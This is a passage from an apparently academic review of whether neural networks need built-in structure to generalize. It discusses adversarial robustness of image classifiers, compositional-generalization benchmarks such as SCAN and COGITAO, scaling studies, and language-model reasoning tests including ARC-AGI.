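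A later attack explains some of the apparent resistance. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, added capsules to a ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, and tested both versions on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0% and the capsule network's to 17.3%. The researchers suspected that the repeated routing was masking the gradient, so they bypassed it and attacked the average of the capsules' votes, which reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.8%. With adversarial training, the plain network kept 43.9% robust accuracy and the capsule network 43.7%, so capsules added no robustness beyond what this established method already provided.

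Researchers still publish new capsule networks with claims of robustness. *MSPCaps* (2025) reports that its largest model stays accurate on CIFAR-10 under one-step and ten-step attacks of increasing strength. Given what happened to earlier capsule networks, a test that bypasses the routing would be more convincing.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced only the first layers of standard classifiers with a model of primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The model's filters stay fixed during training and respond to edges of particular orientations and widths, in proportions taken from recordings of monkey neurons. The model also adds random noise that grows with the signal, as in real neurons.

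The prediction came from a comparison of existing networks, in which the networks that more closely matched recordings from this brain area were also more robust to attacks. With the new front end, ResNet-50's average accuracy under a set of small gradient attacks rose from 16.4% to 51.1%, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted the same attacks about as well but lost much more clean accuracy.

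This is one of the better results for added structure, since the front end needs no adversarial examples in training. But the attacks were mild. Those that capped the change to each pixel allowed at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet on RobustBench. The noise also makes gradients unreliable, which Dapello and colleagues tried to overcome by averaging over several random draws. On ImageNet-C's corruptions, accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. A better model of early vision thus helped a great deal against small attacks but very little under distribution shift, as one would expect if the two failures have partly different causes.

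### An ensemble that looked robust

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, also took inspiration from the eye, whose small movements give it slightly different views of a scene. Their network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with noise and small shifts added. Extra classifiers read the network's intermediate layers, and a voting rule combines their answers so that no one classifier dominates. An attacker should then have to fool many layers at many resolutions with a single perturbation.

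The method's reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, above the records at the time. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable images of the target class instead of apparent noise, which suggested that it relied on features similar to those people use.

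Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that its randomness and voting rule severely masked the gradient. They cut robust accuracy from 62% to under 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to under 15% on CIFAR-100 by adapting standard attack techniques to the defence. The recognisable images were therefore poor evidence of robustness, as was a good AutoAttack score for a network with random components.

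The case is relevant to every architectural change in this section because structures borrowed from biology tend to include noise, repeated steps or competition between units. All of these can make a gradient attack fail, whether or not they improve the classifier.

### Feedback and predictive coding

Predictive coding is a neuroscience theory in which each stage of the brain uses feedback to predict the activity of the stage below and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. If a picture of a dog is noisy, later stages that have begun to recognise the dog could help earlier ones suppress marks that don't fit it.

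Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added this process to two existing classifiers in *Predify*. The activity $e_n$ of layer $n$ changes at each step according to

$$e_n(t+1) = \beta\,F_n(t+1) + \lambda\,B_n(t) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t) - \alpha\,\nabla \epsilon_{n-1}(t) .$$

Here $F_n$ is the usual signal from the layer below, $B_n$ is the prediction from the layer above, and the third term keeps some of the layer's previous activity. The last term reduces $\epsilon_{n-1}$, the error in the layer's prediction of the layer below. The feedback connections learn without labels by reconstructing activity on natural images. The classifiers became more resistant to several kinds of corruption and to some attacks. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020), by Huang, Gornet and colleagues, had reported that a related design improved resistance to attacks.

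The gains on corrupted images are more trustworthy than the attack results, because random noise doesn't depend on a gradient. The attack results may reflect gradient masking, as may those for capsule routing, which Sabour and colleagues describe as a form of top-down feedback. A gradient has to pass through every repetition of the loop, and Athalye and colleagues identified long loops as one cause of masking. These experiments also don't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra computation. A fair control would give a one-way network the same number of operations and the same reconstruction training.

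### Classifiers that model how images arise

Ordinary classifiers estimate the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

This is close to what critics mean when they ask for models of how data are generated. A network that has to account for a whole image can't rely only on whichever patch reveals the label.

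Diffusion models, which generate most synthetic images, can work this way. They learn to predict the noise $\epsilon$ that someone has added to a picture, given a description or class. To classify a picture, the system adds noise to it, asks the model to predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)\big\|^2$$

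Here $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$. The method is slow, since it needs many predictions for every candidate label.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Alexander Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts, which are easy cues that go with the label in training but not elsewhere. In one standard test, nearly every waterbird in the training set appears over water and nearly every land bird over land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Once the background separates most of the examples, learning about the bird does little to improve an ordinary classifier's training performance. A generative classifier has to model both the bird and the background. On five benchmarks of images and text, generative classifiers gave the best results to date without being told which cue was misleading. The researchers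 also analyzed a simple case with normally distributed features and found that the advantage depends on the data and that ordinary classifiers can do better.

These results support a version of the critics' argument, because richer modelling of the same data reduced a well-known failure. But they fit the wrong-objective explanation at least as well. A diffusion model is a conventional deep network with no built-in objects or causal graph, but it is trained on a different task.

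The evidence on attacks is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken one generative classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, reported 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion classifier, slightly above the best entry on RobustBench. They designed attacks for their own method, but because it uses random noise and long computation, it needs outside testing before its accuracy is compared with that of the RobustBench entry.

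### Object-centric networks and segmentation models

Object-centric networks try to give each object in a scene its own representation. The usual mechanism, slot attention, starts with a fixed number of vectors called slots, which compete to explain parts of the picture. The share of image location $i$ that goes to slot $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{k_i \cdot q_j}}{\sum_l e^{k_i \cdot q_l}},$$

where $k_i$ describes the location and $q_j$ the slot. Shares add up to 1 across slots, so a location claimed by one slot is mostly lost to the others. After several rounds, each slot should hold one object. The calculation resembles capsule routing, but the slots have no fixed categories and learn by reconstructing the picture, without labels.

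Object-centric models are meant to represent a familiar object in the same way even when its background or neighbours are unfamiliar. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021), Dittadi, Papa and colleagues found something like this on simple artificial scenes. Most changes to individual objects did little harm, but when a change affected the whole image, robustness varied widely between models and kinds of change.

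Slot methods have had much more difficulty with photographs, and a less specialised method has outperformed them. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used large segmentation models, trained on many examples, to outline objects, then passed each object to a classifier separately. This separated objects in unfamiliar scenes better than slot methods did, and classified them better when the background was misleading.

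The comparison supports only part of the missing-structure claim. Representing objects separately does seem to help against misleading backgrounds, as Bengio's lion example would suggest. But the best way to obtain such representations so far has been to train a general network on a lot of segmentation data, which should not be enough according to the claim. The remaining structure is a simple step outside the network that divides the image into parts before classifying it.

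### Training methods built to find causes

A causal relation should hold in every setting, while a coincidental one comes and goes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training method. It changes the objective and not the layers, but it is the most direct attempt to supply the causal ingredient. Given training data from several environments $e$, such as different hospitals, it looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best choice in all of them:

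$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. If a feature predicts the label strongly in one hospital and weakly in another, each hospital would need a different classifier, so the method should discard that feature.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who had proposed IRM, then tested it and other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a common set of seven datasets on which every method gets the same network and the same effort in choosing its settings. On average, no method beat ordinary training on all the pooled environments by more than about one point.

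One of the datasets was the set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which AlexNet had done poorly on the sketches. A ResNet-50 averaged 85.5% accuracy on the unseen styles with ordinary training and 83.5% with IRM. It averaged 86.2% with CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across environments and has no causal basis.

IRM also failed to stand out on coloured digits, a dataset designed to show its strengths, averaging 52.0% against 51.5% for ordinary training. In this dataset, colour predicts the label in training but misleads in one of the tests. When the researchers chose each method's settings using results from the test environment, the scores rose to 67.7% and 57.8%. IRM can therefore find the more stable feature, but researchers can't reliably tell which settings will make it do so without examples from the new environment.

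Earlier papers had reported much larger gains over ordinary training, often because they compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. An objective inspired by causality has not, by itself, produced the predicted improvement. DomainBed doesn't show that causal knowledge is useless, because many features may look stable by chance when there are only a few environments, and IRM's practical version only approximates the condition above.

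### Three architectures in simulated driving

Two studies from 2026 vary both the architecture and the earlier training, so readers can compare how large each effect is. Both studies compare general-purpose designs, without adding symbols, causal models or objects, so they test whether inductive bias of any kind matters much once a network has seen broad data.

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained networks to steer a car from camera images in a simulator based on recorded drives. For the main comparison, the training drives were all on rural roads on dry summer days, with other cars as the only traffic. The tests changed up to three of five factors: the type of road, season, weather, time of day, and whether the car met other cars or animals. A run lasted at most 200 steps at 30 frames a second, just under seven seconds, and succeeded if the car reached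 the end without an event such as a collision or leaving the road.

The researchers compared a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Their average success rates over the changed conditions were 36.9%, 40.4% and 57.2%, respectively. The researchers then fed the transformer features from one of three large networks (DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2), which had been pretrained on other images and whose weights were kept fixed. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

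| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Transformer | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |

The convolutional network and the plain transformer both had perfect scores in the training conditions, but the transformer scored 17 points higher outside them. Adding pretrained features to the transformer raised its score by another 27 to 31 points. Pretraining may have mattered more than the change of architecture, but Mallak and Maalouf tried the features only with the transformer. The features also came from much larger networks, and no test used those networks without their pretraining. BLIP-2 took more than two seconds to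 process a frame, which is too slow for a moving car.

Adding memory gave a less clear result. A transformer that received the last sixteen frames scored 49.2%, eight points below the version that received only one. But it succeeded only 61% of the time in the training conditions, so it had not learned the basic task well enough to be a fair test of memory.

The effect of more driving data is also smaller than reported. Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the training drives from 5 to 14 raised performance by 11.8 points, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. With summer drives in both cases, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

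The best system, using BLIP-2 features, succeeded only 60.6% of the time in a city on a dry summer day. Adding rural night drives to its training set raised this to 70.1%, although none of those drives showed a city. Oddly, even without those drives, the system did better in the city in the rain (80.7%) and at night (84.8%) than on the dry summer day. The recorded routes may have differed in difficulty, in which case the number of changed factors is only a rough guide to how hard a test is.

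### Radiology with and without pretraining

In *nnFoundation* (2026), Harsy, Wald and colleagues ran the comparison that the driving study lacks. They took a convolutional network and a transformer, and trained each both from scratch and after pretraining on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans. In pretraining, the networks filled in hidden blocks of a scan, which needs no labels. They then learned to outline organs or tumours in one collection of scans and took a test on another, from a different hospital, scanner or country. The score is the Dice coefficient,

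$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ is the region that the network marks and $B$ the correct one. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives averages over seven such transfers, multiplied by 100.

| Network | Familiar scans | Shifted scans |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, from scratch | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Convolutional, pretrained | 84.9 | 74.9 |
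| Transformer, from scratch | 65.5 | 51.2 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 82.2 | 72.7 |

When trained from scratch, the convolutional network scored 19 points higher than the transformer on shifted scans, the reverse of their order in the driving study. After pretraining, the lead shrank to 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Convolution builds in the assumption that nearby points belong together, which helps when labelled scans are few. The transformer can learn much the same thing from enough unlabelled scans, as the data-and-scale explanation predicts. Neither design is always more robust, and a transformer-based Go program could also still be beaten by adversarial play.

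The transformer's 21-point gain on shifted scans should be read with some caution, because part of it reflects a failure to learn from scratch rather than brittleness. Harsy and colleagues used a short training schedule for these tests, which puts a network without pretraining at a disadvantage. The transformer also had 674 million weights, compared with the convolutional network's 102 million. On bladder cancer, the transformer trained from scratch scored only 0.05 out of 1 for tracing the tumour's surface on familiar scans, compared with 0.64 after pretraining.

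Both pretrained networks still lost about ten points under the shift, and pretraining may have made the test scans less new to them. The researchers removed exact copies of test images from the pretraining set, but a collection from 125 sources is likely to contain scans from similar machines and patients, so domain contamination is a concern here too.

Architecture mattered more when it matched a specific property of the data. Some scans have much coarser detail in one direction than in the others, but a network with cube-shaped filters treats all three directions alike. On a pancreas dataset of this kind, a fixed network scored 56.5 when trained from scratch and 61.8 after pretraining. A network whose layers were fitted to the shape of the scans scored 63.7 from scratch, so fitting the layers helped more than pretraining on 2.1 million extra scans. Combining fitted layers with pretraining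 raised the score to 67.0. These scores are for familiar scans, and the dataset is one of the extreme cases. Across 34 datasets, fitting the pretrained network to the scans added 1.2 points on average.

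## Tests of rules, recombination and reasoning

Researchers often cannot tell whether a test photograph or scan is new to a network, or whether it contains enough information for a correct answer. They can avoid both problems by writing the rule that generates a task, because they then know the right answer to every new case and exactly which cases the network has seen.

Many such tests measure compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability and so cannot be good models of the mind.

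### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the "dax" example into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to translate the commands into actions. These networks read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read.

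When the researchers chose the training commands at random, the networks did very well. The best one learned from 80% of the commands and got 99.8% of the rest right. Even with 4% of the commands for training, accuracy was about 93%.

The test closest to "dax" gave the opposite result. The training set included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, but "jump" only by itself. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, and the best got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. When they held out "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. Turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce that action in many sequences, but a jump only on its own.

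The network had not learned that jumping is the same sort of action as running, which helps to explain the failure. In its internal summaries of the commands, "run" scored 0.73 with "look" on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, but the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15.

The networks also did poorly when a command required more actions than any in training. The best network, trained on commands that take up to 22 actions, got 20.8% of those that take 24 to 48 right. Telling it when to stop raised this to 60.2%, so part of the failure came from stopping at the wrong point.

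Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules, such as "to do something twice, do it and then do it again", although the training commands contained enough evidence for them. But accuracy on "jump" rose to 38.3% when training included eight different longer commands containing it, and to 88.4% with 32. The failure therefore shows that these networks need more examples than a person would, but not that they can never learn the pattern.

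Changes to the architecture helped too. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that did much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on the original scores, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization, so a high score may not be evidence of it.

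### The same test after different training

Six years later the same two researchers nearly eliminated the "jump" failure by changing how they trained the network. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer on a long series of small problems. Each problem came with its own study examples and new instructions to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from one problem to the next, so the network could not store them in its weights and had to work them out from the study examples each time.

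One study tested people for comparison, using an invented language in which "dax", "wif" and "lug" stand for red, green and blue circles, and other words control how the circles are arranged. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, 25 people answered 80.7% of new instructions exactly right.

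The network had trained on 100,000 other languages of this kind but never on this one. In the most systematic of ten training runs, it was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers, and every time when they took its most probable answer. Its mistakes also resembled people's, which is less impressive given that the researchers had put typical human mistakes into its training at about the rate people make them.

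On SCAN's "jump" test, a transformer got 99.27% of the commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with the new training. The researchers adjusted how the network read its study examples, but they used only standard components and added no symbolic machinery. This is strong evidence that systematic recombination does not require a special architecture.

However, the new training supplied some of the missing knowledge. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created the training problems by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. A network trained on many problems in which "jump" and "walk" swap meanings can learn that the two words behave alike, which the earlier networks had failed to learn. The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of new problems. The error rate was still 100% on longer action sequences and on three tests of new sentence structures in another benchmark. Lake and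 Baroni concluded that the method works when a new problem resembles the training problems as a whole, even if the particular instructions are new.

In a later paper, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained in a similar way on many tasks could combine rules about colours and animals in new ways. Like people, it learned these rules better when similar examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

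### Tasks graded by the memory they need

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) focus on input length in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them for inputs of any length.

- Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. To tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a machine has to remember only "odd so far" or "even so far".
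- Context-free tasks may need a stack, a pile of items in which only the top one is within reach. To reverse a string, a machine piles up the symbols and then takes them off again.
- Context-sensitive tasks may need a tape on which the machine can move back and forth. To repeat a string, it has to return to the first symbol, which a stack would have buried.

Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 such tasks. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. Some of the recurrent networks had a stack or a tape attached, which they had to learn to use. The table shows the percentage of symbols that the best network of each kind got right. Guessing gives 50%, except on sorting, where it gives 20%. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a better internal memory, which it can use to count.

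| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
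| Tasks solved (90% or more), of 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

This is some of the best evidence for the missing-structure claim. Adding a suitable memory raised accuracy from near chance to perfect with the same training data, while more data and longer training didn't help the networks that lacked it. The researchers also looked inside the network with a stack and found that it had learned to reverse a string by the expected method, adding each symbol to the stack and then removing them in turn.

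Some of the transformer's failure may come from how transformers represent position, and not from a lack of memory. A transformer receives a code for the position of each symbol, and positions beyond 40 never occurred in training. Activity in its first layer looked normal for strings of 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. The transformer failed with all five kinds of position code that the researchers tried.

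The experiment also favoured the added memories, since the researchers chose tasks that need a stack or a tape. Even the tape didn't help with multiplication, where the number of steps grows with the square of the input's length. In the main experiments, the networks also had to answer directly, without writing down intermediate results.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cites these results to argue more generally that a model works outside its training data only if it carries out a procedure with the same structure as the one that generated the data. An approximation may look accurate near the training examples, but its errors grow with distance from them. On the paper's account, every known repair works because a person built the right structure into the network beforehand.

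The stack and the tape fit this description, but the networks still had to learn to use them through the usual gradual adjustment of weights, which leaves small numerical errors. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly on some tasks as these errors built up, yet the best networks scored 100% on strings up to twelve times longer than any in training. An imperfectly learned procedure can therefore work on much longer inputs when the network has the right kind of memory.

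### Three experiments on scale

If wider training can teach recombination, perhaps simply making the datasets and networks larger would be enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report that it can be. They built families of artificial tasks from a set of $M$ modules, each of which is a matrix $\Theta_k$. A task combines a few modules in chosen proportions $z_k$ and applies the result to an input $x$:

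$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big)$$

$\Omega$ is the same for every task, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A plain fully connected network receives $x$ and a description of the task, and has to predict the output. Each task uses three of the 16 modules, which gives 560 possible selections. Each of the three proportions can take six values, so there are 120,960 tasks in total.

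After training on some of the tasks, networks predicted the outputs of the others almost perfectly. They scored at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect, with all six ways of describing a task, including one that gave only example inputs and outputs. Larger networks did better, although they also had more room to memorize. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can represent the whole family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they did not prove that training will find such a network.

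The training tasks also had to cover the family well. Performance fell if a module was missing or rare, or if one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. SCAN's "jump" test has the last of these gaps, because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. The failure of networks on that test is therefore consistent with the success of scaling here.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training images separately from the variety of combinations they show. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape, and tested it on pairings it had not seen. In one experiment each property had three values, and each value appeared in training with only one value of the other property. With four times as many images, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower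 on new pairings than on familiar ones. When training covered more than three-quarters of the possible pairings, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

The experiment on quantity was bound to be difficult. If every red object in the training set is a square and every square is red, the label "red" could just as well mean "square", and more pictures of red squares won't show which is meant. A person would get it right only by already knowing what the word means. In a fairer test, each of three digits appeared in two of three colours during training. This gave the network evidence that digit and colour are separate properties, but its accuracy on digits still fell by about 78 points when each appeared in its remaining colour.

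Uselis and colleagues also found a pattern in the networks that succeeded. These networks represented a combination as roughly the sum of a vector for each property, so that "red square" is "red" plus "square". A network with this structure can work out a pairing it has never seen:

$$v_{\text{blue square}} = v_{\text{red square}} + v_{\text{blue circle}} - v_{\text{red circle}}$$

The researchers proved that if the vectors add up exactly and are sufficiently independent, seeing each value in two pairings is enough to recognise all the other pairings. Networks trained from scratch developed this additive structure only after seeing most of the pairings. CLIP and DINO, which were trained on far more images, had some of this structure. They recognised some properties in new pairings more than 90% of the time but did much worse on other properties.

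The third experiment gives the least support to the idea that scale helps. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) made grids of coloured shapes and trained networks to transform them. In a typical case, a network learned to move shapes up, rotate them and mirror them, along with most of the sequences of two such steps. It then had to move and rotate a shape, a sequence missing from its training. The best design got 81% of the familiar tasks exactly right but only 0.1% of the new ones. The networks had about 1 million weights each. Neither making them larger nor increasing the training examples from 100,000 to 1 million improved the results substantially.

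In some runs, the networks' wrong answers were often the right answers to other instructions. In the run with a million examples, 73% of the network's answers to the new task matched sequences it had learned in training for other instructions. When the researchers used only movements in different directions, which are easier to combine, networks got 30% to 51% of the new sequences right.

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they increased different things.

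| Study | Variety in training | What the researchers increased | Effect on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redhardt and colleagues | Often hundreds or thousands of distinct tasks | Distinct tasks and network size | Large gains from both, if the tasks cover all the modules |
| Uselis and colleagues | Three or more values of each property | Images of the same pairings | Little gain |
| Uselis and colleagues | Three or more values of each property | Distinct pairings | Large gains |
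| Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues | Three transformations and fewer than a dozen sequences | Examples of the same sequences and network size | No substantial gain |

Training on more combinations helps far more than adding examples of the same few, which does little. The COGITAO software offers 28 transformations, but each experiment on new sequences used only three, so a larger network had little variety to learn from. Training on many sequences drawn from all 28 would show whether these networks cannot recombine transformations or have just seen too few examples of recombination.

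The missing-structure claim still has some force here, because people need far less variety than networks do and the real world has too many combinations for any dataset to cover. Uselis and colleagues found that even common nouns and adjectives rarely appear together in the 400-million-image version of LAION, whose captions rarely or never mention a "melted apple", for example. *-CFQ* (2020), an earlier study of questions about a database, also found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the problem remained difficult at every size. Architecture also affects how much data a network needs. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned to recombine from fewer tasks than plain networks did.

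### Word problems and puzzles for language models

Language models have seen far more varied data than any of these small networks, and critics have looked for the same weakness in them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

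Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that chance could explain much of the variation between versions. A model that is right 80% of the time will vary from one set of 100 questions to another with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four percentage points. A change of a few points therefore proves little, although chance can't explain the effect of the irrelevant remarks. Rocha and colleagues still cite *GSM-Symbolic* for its conclusion that language models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning". That was a very broad conclusion to draw from the models of 2024.

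*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks need 1,023. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Close to that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit.

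Alex Lawsen soon pointed out that some of the answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models easily solved very large river-crossing puzzles when given only solvable ones, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

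The remaining failure is real, but a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that a model hasn't learned the rule. Most people would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer, it will complete eight disks, which take 255 moves, 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time.

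Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues ran a small test in which they gave each of several newer models five worked examples of grid transformations and then asked it to transform another grid. When the instructions named the transformations in plain words, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 of 50 tasks whose sequence of steps appeared in the examples, but only 14 of 50 with a new sequence. OpenAI's o3 solved 19 and 4, respectively. The gap is large, but the researchers asked each question only once and counted a single wrong cell as a failure. They also could not know what the models had seen in training. Google and OpenAI have since replaced these two models with stronger ones.

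### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI tests more than recombination, because the solver also has to discover each puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small games, when it appeared in March 2026. Eight months later, ARC Prize measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% with its standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

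These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen, since each puzzle has its own rule. But they don't show that the models can handle every kind of novelty. The puzzles use a common set of ideas, such as symmetry, counting and the movement of objects, and developers can train on the published puzzles and make many more like them. High scores may therefore reflect wide coverage of possible combinations, which is also why scaling worked for Redhardt and colleagues. That would support the data-and-scale explanation, because the missing-structure claim implies that no amount of coverage would be enough.

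Rocha and colleagues point to a difference between ARC solvers that fits their own view better. Systems that write a program for each puzzle do best when the solution requires precise steps in the right order, while networks that produce the answer directly do best when it depends on visual resemblance. This suggests that an explicit program still helps with some problems, even if a network writes it.

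### Written reasoning, tools and test setups as structure

The improvement on ARC-AGI is hard to interpret because recent systems do more than pass an input once through a network. The most important addition is written reasoning. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each word or symbol it produces, but it can take many more steps if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. For instance, to find out whether a string has an odd number of 1s, it can write "odd" or "even" after each digit, so that each step depends only on the last result and the next digit. The text serves as memory, like the tape in Delétang and colleagues' experiments.

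This notepad required no change to the architecture, because language models already took their own output as input before anyone trained them to reason at length. The objective or the training method may therefore explain more of the old failure than the architecture does. Errors can still accumulate across written steps, as the Tower of Hanoi shows.

Tool use fits the missing-structure claim better. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the program applies its rule exactly, however long the input. The combined system is close to the hybrid of neural network and symbolic machinery that Marcus asked for. But the network itself has no symbolic components and learned to write programs from data. Scores with tools therefore show that explicit symbols are useful for carrying out a rule, but not whether a network needs them built in to discover one.

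Test setups are harder to classify, because a setup may just give a model more room for notes, or it may contain its designers' solution to part of the task. On the third version of ARC-AGI, the adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, but most of the progress since March doesn't depend on it. Running an older model in the adapted setup would help explain the rest. If the older model gained as much, most of those 30 points would be due to the surrounding software. A much smaller gain would suggest that newer models had learned to use that software.

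## Failures found in Go programs, medicine and driving

Researchers have also found failures in systems that people already use. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, is the best-studied case. It normally plays far better than any person, so general weakness can't explain its failures, and the rules of Go make it clear who won a game.

### How a loop of stones fools KataGo

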